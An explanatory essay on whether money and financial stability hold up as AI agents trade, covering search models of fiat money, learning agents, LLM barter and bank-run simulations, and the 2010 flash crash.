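In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, the writer Rohit Krishnan and the economist Alex Imas expect that AI agents will soon outnumber people by ten to one, a hundred to one, or more. At ten to one, people would make up about 9% of traders. If every agent refused money and traders met at random, people could not keep money in use on their own. In practice, people would look for sellers who accepted it, and an agent that refused money while others accepted it would lose most of its trade.

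Agents could also make money less robust by getting better at finding traders who want their goods. If half the traders an agent met wanted its good, money would fail once half the population refused it. The failure would do less harm, because barter would work in one meeting in four.

The tipping point also depends on what a seller gives up. Suppose that making a good costs half of what it is worth to the buyer, that half of the traders hold coins, and that a benefit loses 5% of its value over the average wait to meet someone who makes what you want. By Rupert and colleagues' formula, money then needs 20% acceptance instead of 10%. If traders who hold coins can go on making goods, the figure falls to about 11%. If goods also cost nothing to make, the tipping point disappears, because a seller gives up nothing by taking a coin and gains from any chance of spending it. An agent that sells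 access to a database is close to this last case, because it can keep selling while it holds a balance, and answering one more query costs it very little.

### Taxes, legal tender and inflation

The model does not include a government. In practice, taxes give some people a use for dollars even if shops refuse them, and so do legal tender laws, which oblige creditors to accept the currency in payment of debts. If such people made up 15% of traders in the example and always accepted dollars, everyone else would do better by accepting dollars too, so universal refusal would no longer be an equilibrium.

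Inflation has the opposite effect. It cannot occur in the basic model, where a coin always buys one good. *A Dynamic Analysis of Nash Equilibria in Search Models with Fiat Money* (Bonetto and Iacopetta, 2018) represents inflation as a tax on holding money: officials confiscate coins from random holders and spend them on goods. When the tax is heavy, some traders keep their goods instead of taking coins. Bonetto and Iacopetta mention a textbook case from Moscow in the late 1980s, when some people preferred cigarettes to roubles. AI agents can revise their choices faster than households, so they could be quicker to abandon a currency that was losing value.

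### Would learning agents discover money?

Kiyotaki and Wright assume that traders already know how everyone else behaves. In 1990 the economists Ramon Marimon, Ellen McGrattan and Thomas Sargent replaced these traders with simple learning programs. They used an earlier version of the model, from 1989, in which ordinary goods can serve as money. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a lecture with working code, explains and repeats their experiments.

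The economy has three groups of traders and three goods, which we can call salt, cloth and cattle. Weavers make cloth and want salt, herders raise cattle and want cloth, and salt-makers want cattle, so no two groups want each other's goods. Salt is the cheapest to store and cattle the most expensive.

Salt becomes money in what Kiyotaki and Wright call the fundamental equilibrium. Herders swap their cattle for salt, which they do not want, and then swap the salt for cloth. In the speculative equilibrium, weavers also accept cattle, despite the burden of keeping them, because they expect to trade them to salt-makers.

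Each learning agent had a list of if-then rules, such as "if I hold cloth and my partner holds salt, offer to trade". When several rules applied, the agent used the one with the highest score. A rule's score rose when it led to a good outcome, and part of the reward passed back to the earlier rule that had made the outcome possible. A herder could therefore learn that taking salt was worthwhile because it led to cloth later.

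With 50 in each group, the agents learned to use salt as money. In theory, herders should hold salt half the time. After 1,000 periods, they held it 51% of the time in the original experiment and 53% in QuantEcon's.

The agents did not always reach the equilibrium that theory predicts. When the researchers raised the benefit of consuming a good from 100 to 500, patient weavers should have begun to speculate in cattle, holding them 29% of the time, but they almost never did. The weavers had learned a crude rule, to consume whatever they were holding unless a better rule applied. A weaver who took cattle would have eaten them for no benefit, so the weavers never found out that salt-makers would buy them.

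Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent then gave 48 of the 150 agents tokens that had no use in themselves. By period 1,250, 46% of weavers, 28% of herders and 21% of salt-makers held one. QuantEcon's agents accepted and spent the tokens. This comes closest to showing that software agents can discover fiat money on their own, but the design favoured that result. Tokens cost nothing to store, whereas each good cost between 9 and 29 per period to store, so an agent had some reason to take a token even if nobody else would accept it. QuantEcon also warns that agents starting from random rules sometimes settle into a pattern with little trade.

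All the agents in a group shared one set of rules and scores, so they experimented at the same time. Copies of a single AI model would be similarly correlated.

### Language-model agents without money

LLM agents are trained on text about money, so they might not have to discover it themselves. They also might not need it if they can search for trading partners more thoroughly than people do. Krishnan and Imas tested both possibilities by giving each agent one good and the goal of getting another. Each agent could take one action per round and succeeded if it got the good it was assigned to seek.

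With barter alone, small groups traded well, but the success rate fell below 50% once groups reached 8 to 12 members. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Eight agents form 28 pairs, twelve form 66, and a hundred form 4,950. Trades that pass goods around a ring are even harder to find, because twelve agents can form about 40 million rings that include all of them.

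Krishnan and Imas then added a central planner, which improved the results only slightly. Next they let the agents issue IOUs, promises to deliver something later. A few more trades went through, but the agents never used the IOUs as money, even though they said in conversation that doing so would be sensible.

Finally, the researchers gave the agents an exchange where they could post bids and offers in a common currency. Every agent got what it wanted, and the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents. In one run with eight agents, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23.

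The perfect score shows only that the agents could use a market they were given. The designers supplied the exchange and the currency and assumed that both worked smoothly, and prices in the eight-agent run never moved. No agent had to consider whether the next trader would accept the money, which is the central question in Kiyotaki and Wright's model.

The exchange introduced a currency and a central marketplace together, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement came from money. The planner's poor results do not settle this, because they were probably due to how the models carried out the task rather than to any need for money in planning. Every agent got its good on the exchange, so a complete set of matches existed. An ordinary program that knew what each agent had and wanted could have found those matches by going from each agent to the owner of the good it wanted until it got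 back to the first agent.

The set-up may also have contributed to the failure of the IOUs. Once an agent had the one good it wanted, it had no reason to accept anything more, so IOUs could circulate only among agents still looking for theirs. By contrast, traders in Kiyotaki and Wright's model keep trading indefinitely, and Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent's agents had hundreds of periods to learn. LLM agents in naming games agree on a name without help, but they choose from a list and gain points as soon as they match. To accept an IOU as money, an agent has to give up something now and trust that a third party will take the IOU later.

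Much simpler software has reached a common money in a simulated economy that began with no markets. The economists Howitt and Clower simulated traders who followed basic rules and dealt through specialist trading firms. Markets developed under a wide range of conditions, and in nearly every case where they did, a single good came to serve as money in every trade. This suggests that Krishnan and Imas's agents were held back more by a lack of dealers and time than by a lack of intelligence.

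Agents entering commerce today do not have to invent money, since dollars already exist. Their perfect record on the exchange is therefore more relevant to whether they will keep using money than their failure to turn IOUs into a currency.

### Could a shared record replace money?

Money is needed only when trading partners with matching wants are rare, promises to pay later are unreliable, and traders cannot see one another's past conduct. AI agents might remove the last of these obstacles, because software can record every transaction and check the record before each new one.

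In *Money is memory*, the economist Narayana Kocherlakota compared economies that have money with economies that have what he called memory, meaning that each person knows the full history of everyone they have dealt with, directly or indirectly. Nobody in either kind of economy can bind themselves to keep a promise. He proved that any pattern of trade that money makes possible is also possible with memory.

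Suppose a baker supplies bread to a cobbler, the cobbler makes shoes for a farmer, and the farmer supplies flour to the baker. A single coin can pay for all three, passing from the cobbler to the baker, then to the farmer, and back to the cobbler. If they have a shared record, they don't need the coin. The farmer can see that the baker has supplied bread, and hands over the flour because the cobbler would otherwise see the refusal and withhold the shoes. In general, traders can work out from the record how many coins each person would have held, and treat that person as if they held that many.

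A full record can sometimes do more than money. An empty purse doesn't show whether its owner was ill or idle, but a record can, and traders could then choose to supply the person who was ill. A record can also show that someone obtained their money by fraud.

Agents with a common ledger could therefore do without coins in principle, but only under demanding conditions. The ledger has to attach each history to an identity that its owner cannot shed. Otherwise, a company whose agent had cheated could replace it with a new one that had a clean record. Traders could refuse to supply newcomers until the newcomers had contributed something, but this would also keep out honest ones. Companies would also have to reveal whom they dealt with and what they bought. A coin avoids these problems because the seller needs to know only that it is genuine.

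The agents would also have to compare unlike things. If one agent has translated a contract and another has supplied an hour of computing, the others need some way to decide which is owed more. The simplest solution is to give each contribution a number of points and let agents spend them. The ledger then records balances in a common unit that everyone accepts as payment, much as a bank account does, so the agents have reinvented electronic money.

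Even a ledger without points would be a convention. An agent that supplies computing today in return for a ledger entry gains only if other agents respect that entry tomorrow. It faces the same choice as the seller who is offered a coin, except that its decision depends on the share of traders who respect the ledger rather than the share who accept money. If there are two ledgers, agents also have to agree on which to use.

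Good record-keeping does not remove this need for agreement. In 2016 users of Ethereum, a public ledger for a digital currency, disagreed over whether to reverse a large theft. The ledger split into two versions that shared a history up to that point but had separate currencies afterwards. Both versions were accurate by their own rules, so people had to choose between them by judging which one others would use.

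### How agents pay in 2026

Mastercard is seeking agents' purchases, and some agents already pay with cryptocurrency, as PYMNTS reported. Cards and bank transfers move ordinary bank deposits, so an agent that uses them relies on the same currency as its principal. Cryptocurrency can depart further from that currency, depending on the type. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed value, usually one dollar. An agent that pays with dollar stablecoins still counts in dollars, and the seller still wants the token because it can be exchanged for them. A token whose value floats against the dollar would have to gain acceptance without that fixed link.

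Principals have a strong reason to keep their agents using existing currencies. They pay wages, rent and taxes in those currencies, so an agent's earnings in any other form are of little use to them until converted. This holds even if the agents trade mostly with one another.

Agents could therefore go on using dollars while changing which claims to dollars they hold. A bank deposit is a bank's promise to pay dollars, and a stablecoin is a similar promise by its issuer. Either promise can fail if too many holders ask for their dollars at once, even when nobody doubts the dollar itself.

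## Do AI depositors and lenders make runs more likely?

A run happens when depositors or lenders rush to withdraw their money, or refuse to renew their loans, because each expects the others to do the same. Banks are exposed to runs because they let depositors withdraw at any time but lend most of the money for years. When withdrawals exceed a bank's cash, it has to sell loans and bonds quickly, often at a loss, which leaves less for the depositors who stayed. Investment funds can fail in the same way.

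### How a sound bank can fail

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of bank runs in 1983, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) explains it with a numerical example. One hundred people each deposit $1. The bank buys an asset that pays $2 per dollar invested if held to the end, but only $1 if sold early. A quarter of the depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows who they will be when the deposits are made. The bank promises $1.28 to those who withdraw early and $1.813 to those who wait.

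If only those 25 withdraw early, the bank can keep both promises. Paying them takes $32, and the remaining $68 doubles to $136, or $1.813 for each of the other 75. Cautious depositors prefer this to holding the asset themselves, because it insures them against having to sell early for $1.

Now let *f* be the share of depositors who withdraw early. For each dollar deposited, the bank pays out 1.28*f* and the rest doubles, so each depositor who waits gets

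2(1 − 1.28*f*)/(1 − *f*).

The payout for waiting falls below $1.28 when *f* exceeds 0.5625, so waiting is still better if 56 people withdraw but worse if 57 do. If 79 withdraw, the bank runs out of money before it has paid them all. The model has two equilibria. In one, only the people who need cash withdraw. In the other, everyone withdraws, and depositors get back $1 each on average. Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* explains that a panic can be irrational for the group but rational for each person who joins it.

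Since 25 depositors withdraw early in any case, a run requires about 31 more to withdraw, or 42% of the 75 patient depositors. If agents built on one model managed that share of the patient deposits and withdrew them all at once, the other depositors would do better to withdraw too, even if the agents had withdrawn for a bad reason. Suspicion could start a run sooner, because a patient depositor who cared only about the average payoff should withdraw once the chance of a full run exceeded about 35%.

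Diamond argues that a run on a bank that nobody had doubted needs a trigger that nearly all depositors see and believe that others see. A newspaper story could set off a run even if many readers knew it was wrong, because they might expect other readers to act on it. A bank is safer when its depositors get their information from different sources. Thousands of agents that use the same model and read the same news feed would remove some of that protection.

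The bank in the example could prevent runs by refusing to pay more than 25 early withdrawals. Patient depositors would then know they would get $1.813 if they waited, so they would have no reason to hurry. But a real bank does not know how many customers need cash early, so a limit would sometimes deny cash to people who need it. Government deposit insurance avoids this problem because the state can use taxes to cover the bank's promises to depositors.

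### How private information can select one outcome

Diamond and Dybvig's model does not predict which of the two equilibria will occur. In 1998 Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, studying currency attacks, showed that only one equilibrium can remain when people have slightly different private information. *Ex Machina* (2026), by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, applies this method to withdrawals from an investment fund.

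The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can choose whether to redeem. An investor who redeems a share gets 1 immediately. One who stays gets 2θ later if nobody redeems, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the strength of the fund's investments. Redemptions reduce this payoff, because the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise 1 in cash. Whatever the others do, investors should redeem if θ is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.77. When everyone knows that θ lies between these values, there are two equilibria, as in the bank.

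Suppose instead that each investor sees only a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. An investor whose estimate is just above 0.5 has to consider that others may have estimates below 0.5 and will certainly redeem. This makes redeeming the better choice for that investor too, and then for someone with a slightly higher estimate, and so on upwards. The same reasoning works downwards from investors who will certainly stay, which leaves a single cutoff below which investors redeem and above which they stay.

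Investors redeem if their estimate is below a cutoff and stay if it is above. An investor whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff cannot tell whether the other estimates are mostly higher or lower, so every number of other redemptions from 0 to 29 is equally likely. Averaging the payoff from staying over these cases gives a cutoff of about 0.57.

Runs still occur in this model. If θ is 0.55, everyone redeems for 1, even though the fund would pay each of them 1.10 if they all stayed. The range of θ in which such groundless runs happen depends on the cost of selling early. If the fund had to sell only 1.05 of assets to raise 1, the cutoff would fall to 0.51.

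### Agents that reason and agents that learn

Anand and colleagues then replaced the investors with AI agents. Some ran on DeepSeek's R1, an LLM that writes out its reasoning. When these agents knew θ exactly, they all redeemed if it was below 0.5 and all stayed if it was above 0.77. Between those values they often disagreed, even though they had identical instructions and the researchers had set randomness to a minimum. Some expected the others to stay because that was best for everyone. Others expected caution, or assumed that each investor was equally likely to redeem or stay. The agents could work out how many redemptions would make staying a mistake, but they had no focal point for predicting how many there would be.

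When each agent instead received a private estimate of θ, all 30 reasoned in terms of a cutoff and their redemptions closely followed the theory, so the group was more predictable with less precise information. When agents knew θ, they redeemed less often if the researchers described the same payoffs without mentioning a fund. Anand and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models more cautious about money.

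The researchers also tested agents that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Each agent kept one score for redeeming and another for staying, and adjusted them after each of 500,000 rounds. When θ was known and the fund's return was certain, the agents almost always made the same choice. They redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above, as if each expected the others to redeem or stay with equal probability.

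In a version where the fund could default, θ was the chance that it would earn its full return. Otherwise, investors who stayed got nothing. The average payoff was the same as before. The LLM agents behaved much as they had, but the Q-learning agents began to redeem even when staying was the better choice whatever the others did.

Suppose θ is 0.8, so staying pays 1.6 on average if nobody redeems. Each default lowered an agent's score for staying by 10%, so five in a row would take it from 1.6 to below 1, the value of redeeming. Such streaks are rare, but training was long enough for some to occur. The agent would then redeem and seldom try staying again, so it would not discover its mistake. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

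### LLM agents as depositors and lenders

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven recent LLMs in a simulation called FRAIL. In each bank-run trial, fifteen copies of one model held 15 units of deposits between them for up to twelve rounds. They could not communicate, and saw only the bank's finances and total withdrawals as of the previous round. Withdrawing paid 1 per unit, and staying to the end paid 1.114 if the bank survived. The bank held some cash, but most of its money was in assets worth 1.131 per unit at the end or 0.85 if sold early. It became insolvent once depositors had withdrawn about 8.5 units, or 56.5% of the total.

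The bank failed in 77% of the 35 trials. It survived every trial with DeepSeek's model and failed in every trial with two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and a GLM model. Withdrawing could be a reasonable choice. If the bank failed just past the point of insolvency, a depositor who stayed would recover about 0.84, which is 0.16 less than by leaving. Staying gained only 0.114 if the bank survived, so leaving was better once the chance of failure exceeded about 41%.

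Fu and colleagues also tested debt rollover, in which lenders repeatedly decide whether to renew short-term loans. According to Chicago Booth, runs of this kind spread beyond traditional banks in 2007, with the collapse of the market for asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that finances holdings such as mortgage securities. In the simulation, eight lenders funded a borrower whose first assets would not mature until round 4. Before then, the borrower could raise cash only by selling assets at 70% of their value, so two repayments were enough to make it insolvent.

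The borrower defaulted in 83% of trials, nearly always before its first assets matured. The models' behavior as depositors poorly predicted their behavior as lenders. DeepSeek's lenders made the borrower default every time, while Claude Sonnet 5's let it survive in three trials out of five.

Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which the bank could survive but might easily fail. When they gave it more cash and better returns, it still survived only 3 of 20 trials with four of the models. With these changes, the bank would have stayed solvent until about 77% of deposits had been withdrawn, so the failures didn't happen only because the bank started out close to failing.

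The use of random draws to decide withdrawals may matter more. Each agent reported a probability of withdrawing, and the program then drew its action at random using that probability. An agent that reported 7% in every round would have a 58% chance of withdrawing within twelve rounds, so the bank could fail even if every agent was only slightly inclined to withdraw. The random draws cannot be the whole explanation, because the average reported probability rose towards 53%, but they could have started many of the runs. The instructions also included a reminder that heavy withdrawals might indicate higher risk.

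Fu and colleagues tested each model in only five games, so a model that lost the bank every time might still save it in up to 43% of a larger number of games. Every game also used copies of a single model, whereas a real bank's customers would use different models or none. The researchers did not test people in the same game, so the failure rates do not show that AI depositors are more likely to run than human ones.

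### Why unpaid commitments worked better than paid ones

Fu and colleagues then let agents commit to leaving their money in place, in three ways:

- **Paid commitments.** The bank or borrower offered a bonus to agents who agreed not to withdraw for a set period. It paid the bonus only if it survived.
- **Unpaid agreements.** The bank or borrower asked agents to commit without a bonus. They could leave after giving one round's notice.
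- **Coalitions.** Depositors or lenders organised the commitment themselves. Members could see how much the group had committed and could vote to tell outsiders. Leaving required notice, and nobody could rejoin.

The program enforced each commitment, so an agent could not break it.

| | No commitments | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank survived** | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
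| **Borrower repaid everyone** | 17% | 51% | 63% | 57% |

Coalitions worked partly because, once members had locked in more than about 6.5 of the 15 units, the remaining depositors could not withdraw enough to make the bank insolvent. Coalitions locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round alone. Depositors who had not joined also became less likely to withdraw, with an average probability of about 20%.

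Paid commitments were less effective because the bonuses added to the bank's debts. If the bank promised bonuses worth 0.5 units in total, it could survive only about 6.2 units of withdrawals instead of 8.5. Banks therefore made few offers, and the average amount committed was 8.9 units, compared with 11.9 in coalitions. Paid commitments also came later, when withdrawals might already have weakened the bank.

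Coalitions saved only one more bank than unpaid agreements did, so it is uncertain which works better. Coalitions hardly helped the two GPT-5.6 models, whose bank still failed in nine trials out of ten. Commitments also came with more up-to-date information, and Fu and colleagues did not separate the effect of the information from the effect of the commitment. No depositor in FRAIL ever needed cash, so locking up money did them little harm. But in Diamond's example, a quarter of depositors would regret joining a coalition, and none of them could know this beforehand.

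### A simulation of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served many American technology start-ups, was unusually exposed to a run. US deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and about 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, about 24% of its deposits, and the authorities closed the bank the next day.

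Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, simulated the episode with LLM depositors. The simulated bank had a similar balance sheet and share of uninsured depositors, and depositors could read one another's posts on a network modelled on Twitter activity. In the main simulation, 81.3% of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 34.5% of insured ones. The direction of this gap fits Diamond's account, in which insurance removes the reason to run, but it is more surprising that about a third of insured depositors left.

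The exact rates are doubtful. Any weighted average of 81.3% and 34.5% is at least 34.5%, yet Rajan and Ruaño report that only 30% of the bank's deposits left. The program limited withdrawals in each round, so the rates may include requests that the bank never processed. The instructions also told uninsured depositors that they would probably lose most or all of their money if the bank failed. Rajan and Ruaño estimate that selling the real bank's assets quickly would have recovered about 93 cents per dollar, so an exaggerated warning may explain part of the gap between the two rates.

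The results come from one simulation with 50 depositors per bank, and the researchers scripted part of the bank's decline. They used an LLM, GPT-4.1 mini, to simulate human depositors, not to study AI depositors. Replacing the LLM with a simple formula produced similar overall patterns, which suggests that the outcome depended mainly on the bank's finances and the links between depositors.

Those links could also spread a run to another bank. First Republic, which was modeled as a somewhat stronger bank, failed in 20% of simulations when it shared some depositors with Silicon Valley Bank but had no other connection to it. It failed in 65% when depositors within each bank could also influence one another, and in 85% when news of Silicon Valley Bank's trouble also spread directly. An AI service with customers at many banks could connect them similarly.

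### Chasing interest and reacting to bad news

Banks rely on depositors leaving their money where it is even when a rival pays more. Suppose a bank has made ten-year loans at 3% and pays depositors 1%. If market rates rise and rivals start paying 4%, the bank can still make a profit as long as most depositors stay. If AI agents constantly move deposits to the best rate, the bank must either pay 4% and lose money every year, or sell its loans at a loss to pay the depositors who leave. Krogstrup, Sangill and von Sicard (2024), in *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs*, warned that AI tools could move deposits instantly according to interest rates, perceived safety or other criteria the customer sets.

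An agent that moves deposits to earn more interest can make a later panic easier to start, even if it has no fears about the bank. If ten patient depositors in Diamond's example left for a better rate, 35 depositors in total would withdraw early. A run would then start if about a third of the remaining 65 patient depositors also withdrew, instead of 42% of the original 75.

Agents that react to bad news make runs faster. A bank that loses a quarter of its deposits over a month can borrow, find buyers for its assets or raise capital. If it loses them in an hour, it has little more than the cash it already holds. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices plunge, but a bank promises to pay on demand. Faster withdrawals can therefore cause a bank to fail in a run it would otherwise have survived, even if runs start no more often than before.

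Agents could also make deposits safer. A company with $2.5 million could have its agent divide the money equally among ten banks, so that insurance covered all of it and the company had no reason to join a run. This would transfer risk to the insurer, and the agent might still move the money to earn more interest. Krogstrup and colleagues add that banks could use AI to monitor withdrawals and manage their cash.

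### Could better-informed agents prevent groundless runs?

An agent can read a bank's accounts in seconds and check a rumour before acting on it, which few human depositors do. If agents withdrew only from weak banks, sound ones would be safer and badly run ones would lose funding earlier. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) offers some related evidence from simulated financial markets, where prices moved closer to true value as LLM traders became more common, although more capable models were also more likely to make the same mistakes as one another.

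But the benefit may be small if groundless runs are rare. The economists Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner studied more than 5,000 American bank failures and found that most of the banks were insolvent. Better information could not have saved those banks, though it might have exposed their problems sooner.

Accurate information does not rule out a groundless run either. In the fund described by Anand and colleagues, suppose θ is 0.55 and every private estimate is within 0.01 of it. All the investors know the fund is sound, but every estimate is below the cutoff of 0.57, so all of them redeem. Like the readers who know that a newspaper story is false, they are worried about what the others will do.

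Copies of one model might avoid this problem. If each copy could count on the others to reach the same decision, it would only compare everyone staying with everyone leaving, and would stay with any sound bank. The DeepSeek agents in FRAIL did keep their money in the bank every time. But the R1 agents in the fund, also identical copies, disagreed about what the others would do.

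## What did earlier trading algorithms do to markets?

Banks have little experience with AI depositors, but software has traded on securities markets since the 2000s. Most of those programs followed fixed rules and, unlike current agents, could not reason in language. They still provide the longest record of software taking part in a human institution.

Traders in these markets rely on several expectations:

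- Firms will honour their quotes. If a firm offers shares at $20.02, the first person to accept gets them at that price.
- Someone will usually buy. People hold shares more readily if they expect to be able to sell them within minutes at close to the last price.
- Prices carry information. A pension fund can pay the market price without investigating a company because other traders have already done so.
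- Trades stand. A buyer can safely resell shares only if nobody is going to undo the purchase.

Exchanges can enforce the first and last of these through the way they run their systems, but the second depends mostly on what traders expect of one another, because an exchange cannot make anyone want to buy.

### Cheaper trading and better prices

A market maker is a trader who quotes one price to buy and a slightly higher price to sell, such as $20.00 and $20.02, and earns the difference, called the spread. A narrow spread makes trading cheaper for everyone else. Spreads on American shares narrowed as algorithmic trading became more common, but the two trends could have had separate causes.

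*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2011) used a change at the New York Stock Exchange to isolate the effect of algorithmic trading on liquidity. Until 2003, clerks at the exchange typed in the best available quotes by hand. The exchange then automated the job in stages, starting with six large stocks on 29 January, adding more than 200 over the next two months and finishing on 27 May. Automatic quotes gave algorithms faster information, so the paper could compare stocks that already had them with stocks that did not yet. It followed 1,082 stocks over eight months.

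The quoted cost of trading $10,000 of stock in the largest companies fell by 50 cents (0.50 basis points, or hundredths of a percent), and the cost that traders actually paid fell by 17 cents (0.17 basis points). The quoted cost averaged $5.31 between 2001 and 2005. Market makers lost less to better-informed traders, probably because algorithms could withdraw outdated quotes sooner, and the market makers kept part of this gain as higher revenue. Hendershott and colleagues found no clear effect for small companies, most of which joined on the last day, leaving few stocks to compare them with.

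Prices could still be misleading even where trading was cheap. *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2013) studied 26 high-frequency trading firms, which buy and sell very often and hold each position briefly. In its data, which covered 120 stocks on the Nasdaq exchange in 2008 and 2009, these firms did 42% of the trading in large companies' shares and 18% in small companies' shares.

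The researchers split each price movement into a lasting part, which reflects information, and a temporary part, which soon reverses. If a large sale pushes a share from $20.00 to $19.95 although nothing about the company has changed, the five-cent fall is temporary, and a firm that buys at $19.95 helps correct it. On balance, the fast firms traded with lasting changes and against temporary ones, even on the most volatile days. The version published in 2014 reached the same conclusion.

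However, the firms could predict prices only three or four seconds ahead, and they profited at the expense of traders who were slower to learn the same information. Nasdaq could not identify fast trading by large banks such as Goldman Sachs, so the data exclude it. The study also cannot show how other traders would have behaved without the fast firms. Together, the two papers support the view that algorithms sustained the market's conventions on ordinary days and made them cheaper to use.

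### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the episode in a joint report, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises.

The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Fears about Greek government debt had already unsettled traders. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, the value of unfilled E-mini buy orders had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

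At 2:32 a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this kind, the company had used manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. The regulators did not name the company, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that press reports had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

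High-frequency firms were among the first buyers and accumulated about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and the price fell by 3%. They also traded heavily throughout, which raised the volume that the selling program was tracking. If volume doubles from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, a program set to sell 9% of volume raises its sales from 1,800 to 3,600, even if the extra volume is just the same few contracts changing hands repeatedly.

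In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the high-speed trading firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, because they were mostly trading with one another. The price dropped another 1.7%. Waiting buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 the price fell by 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. The exchange's owner said in a statement published by the SEC that the last 6 points of the fall took five milliseconds. Stop orders for about 400 contracts caused that last part of the fall. A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

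The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had a safeguard against this. Its system stopped all E-mini trades for five seconds, during which traders could enter, change or withdraw orders, and then reopened with an auction that set a single price. Buyers came back, and CME Group, which owns the exchange, reported that the market reopened at about 1,056.5 and then rose by more than 40 points.

The selling program kept running after the halt. By the regulators' figures, it sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt and the other 40,000 or so afterwards, while the price was rising, so the sale cannot explain the crash by itself. The price also depended on whether others were willing to buy, which depended partly on what they expected of one another. Traders had good reason to buy at 1,056 if they thought other buyers would return within a minute, and good reason to wait if they thought others would stay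 away. This resembles the bank with two equilibria. The halt may have moved traders from one equilibrium to the other by letting them see new buy orders arrive before anyone had to trade, though a single episode cannot show that prices would have kept falling without it.

### What the fast firms did and did not do

Many commentators blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested this in *The Flash Crash* (2017), using records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. Of more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that traded all day while keeping their positions small, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders.

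Both on ordinary days and during the crash, these fast firms tended to buy just as the price was rising and sell just as it was falling, and they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Slower market makers changed how they responded to prices during the crash. In the 13 minutes before the halt, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought, far more than the fast firms would hold.

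Their behaviour was therefore stable, but the market had been more fragile than it looked. On the three earlier days the fast firms had accounted for 34% of trading by turning over a small holding again and again. This high volume could give the false impression that somebody would absorb a large sale. The spread did not reveal the fragility either. According to CME Group, it stayed at its minimum of a quarter of a point for most of the hour around the crash. Hendershott and colleagues had measured market quality mainly by spreads, which show how cheaply people can trade small amounts. Spreads can be narrow even when few buyers are left.

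### Buyers disappear from individual shares

A second crisis began in individual shares at about 2:45, as the E-mini was recovering. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved beyond certain limits. Staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong, whether there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, and whether the exchanges would later cancel the day's trades. Each firm had a sensible reason to withdraw, but many withdrew at once. Firms that normally filled small investors' orders themselves sent those orders to the exchanges instead, where they competed for the few buyers left.

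Market makers had a duty to quote prices continuously. A firm that did not want to trade could meet this duty with a stub quote, an offer to buy at one cent or sell at $100,000 that nobody was supposed to accept. When the other buyers had left, orders to sell at any available price reached the stub quotes, and shares sold for one cent. The firms had obeyed the written rule and honoured their quotes, but sellers could no longer rely on finding a buyer at a reasonable price, an expectation the rule was meant to support.

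The failure affected a small share of trading. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98% of the shares traded were sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at least 60% above or below that price. By about 3:00, most prices were back to normal.

### Cancelling trades to protect trust in trading

That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, cancelled every trade priced 60% or more above or below the earlier price. To keep people willing to trade, they suspended the rule that completed trades stand. A small investor whose automatic order had sold a $40 share for a penny might otherwise have concluded that the market was unsafe.

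The 60% cut-off was arbitrary. Someone who had sold that share for $15, 62.5% below $40, got it back, while someone who had sold for $17 did not. The exchanges chose the figure on the day. Their cancellation rules, adopted only seven months earlier (Bloomberg Law, *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*), let them pick a higher threshold than the standard one, and the SEC (2010) found that the unclear way they picked 60% caused further confusion.

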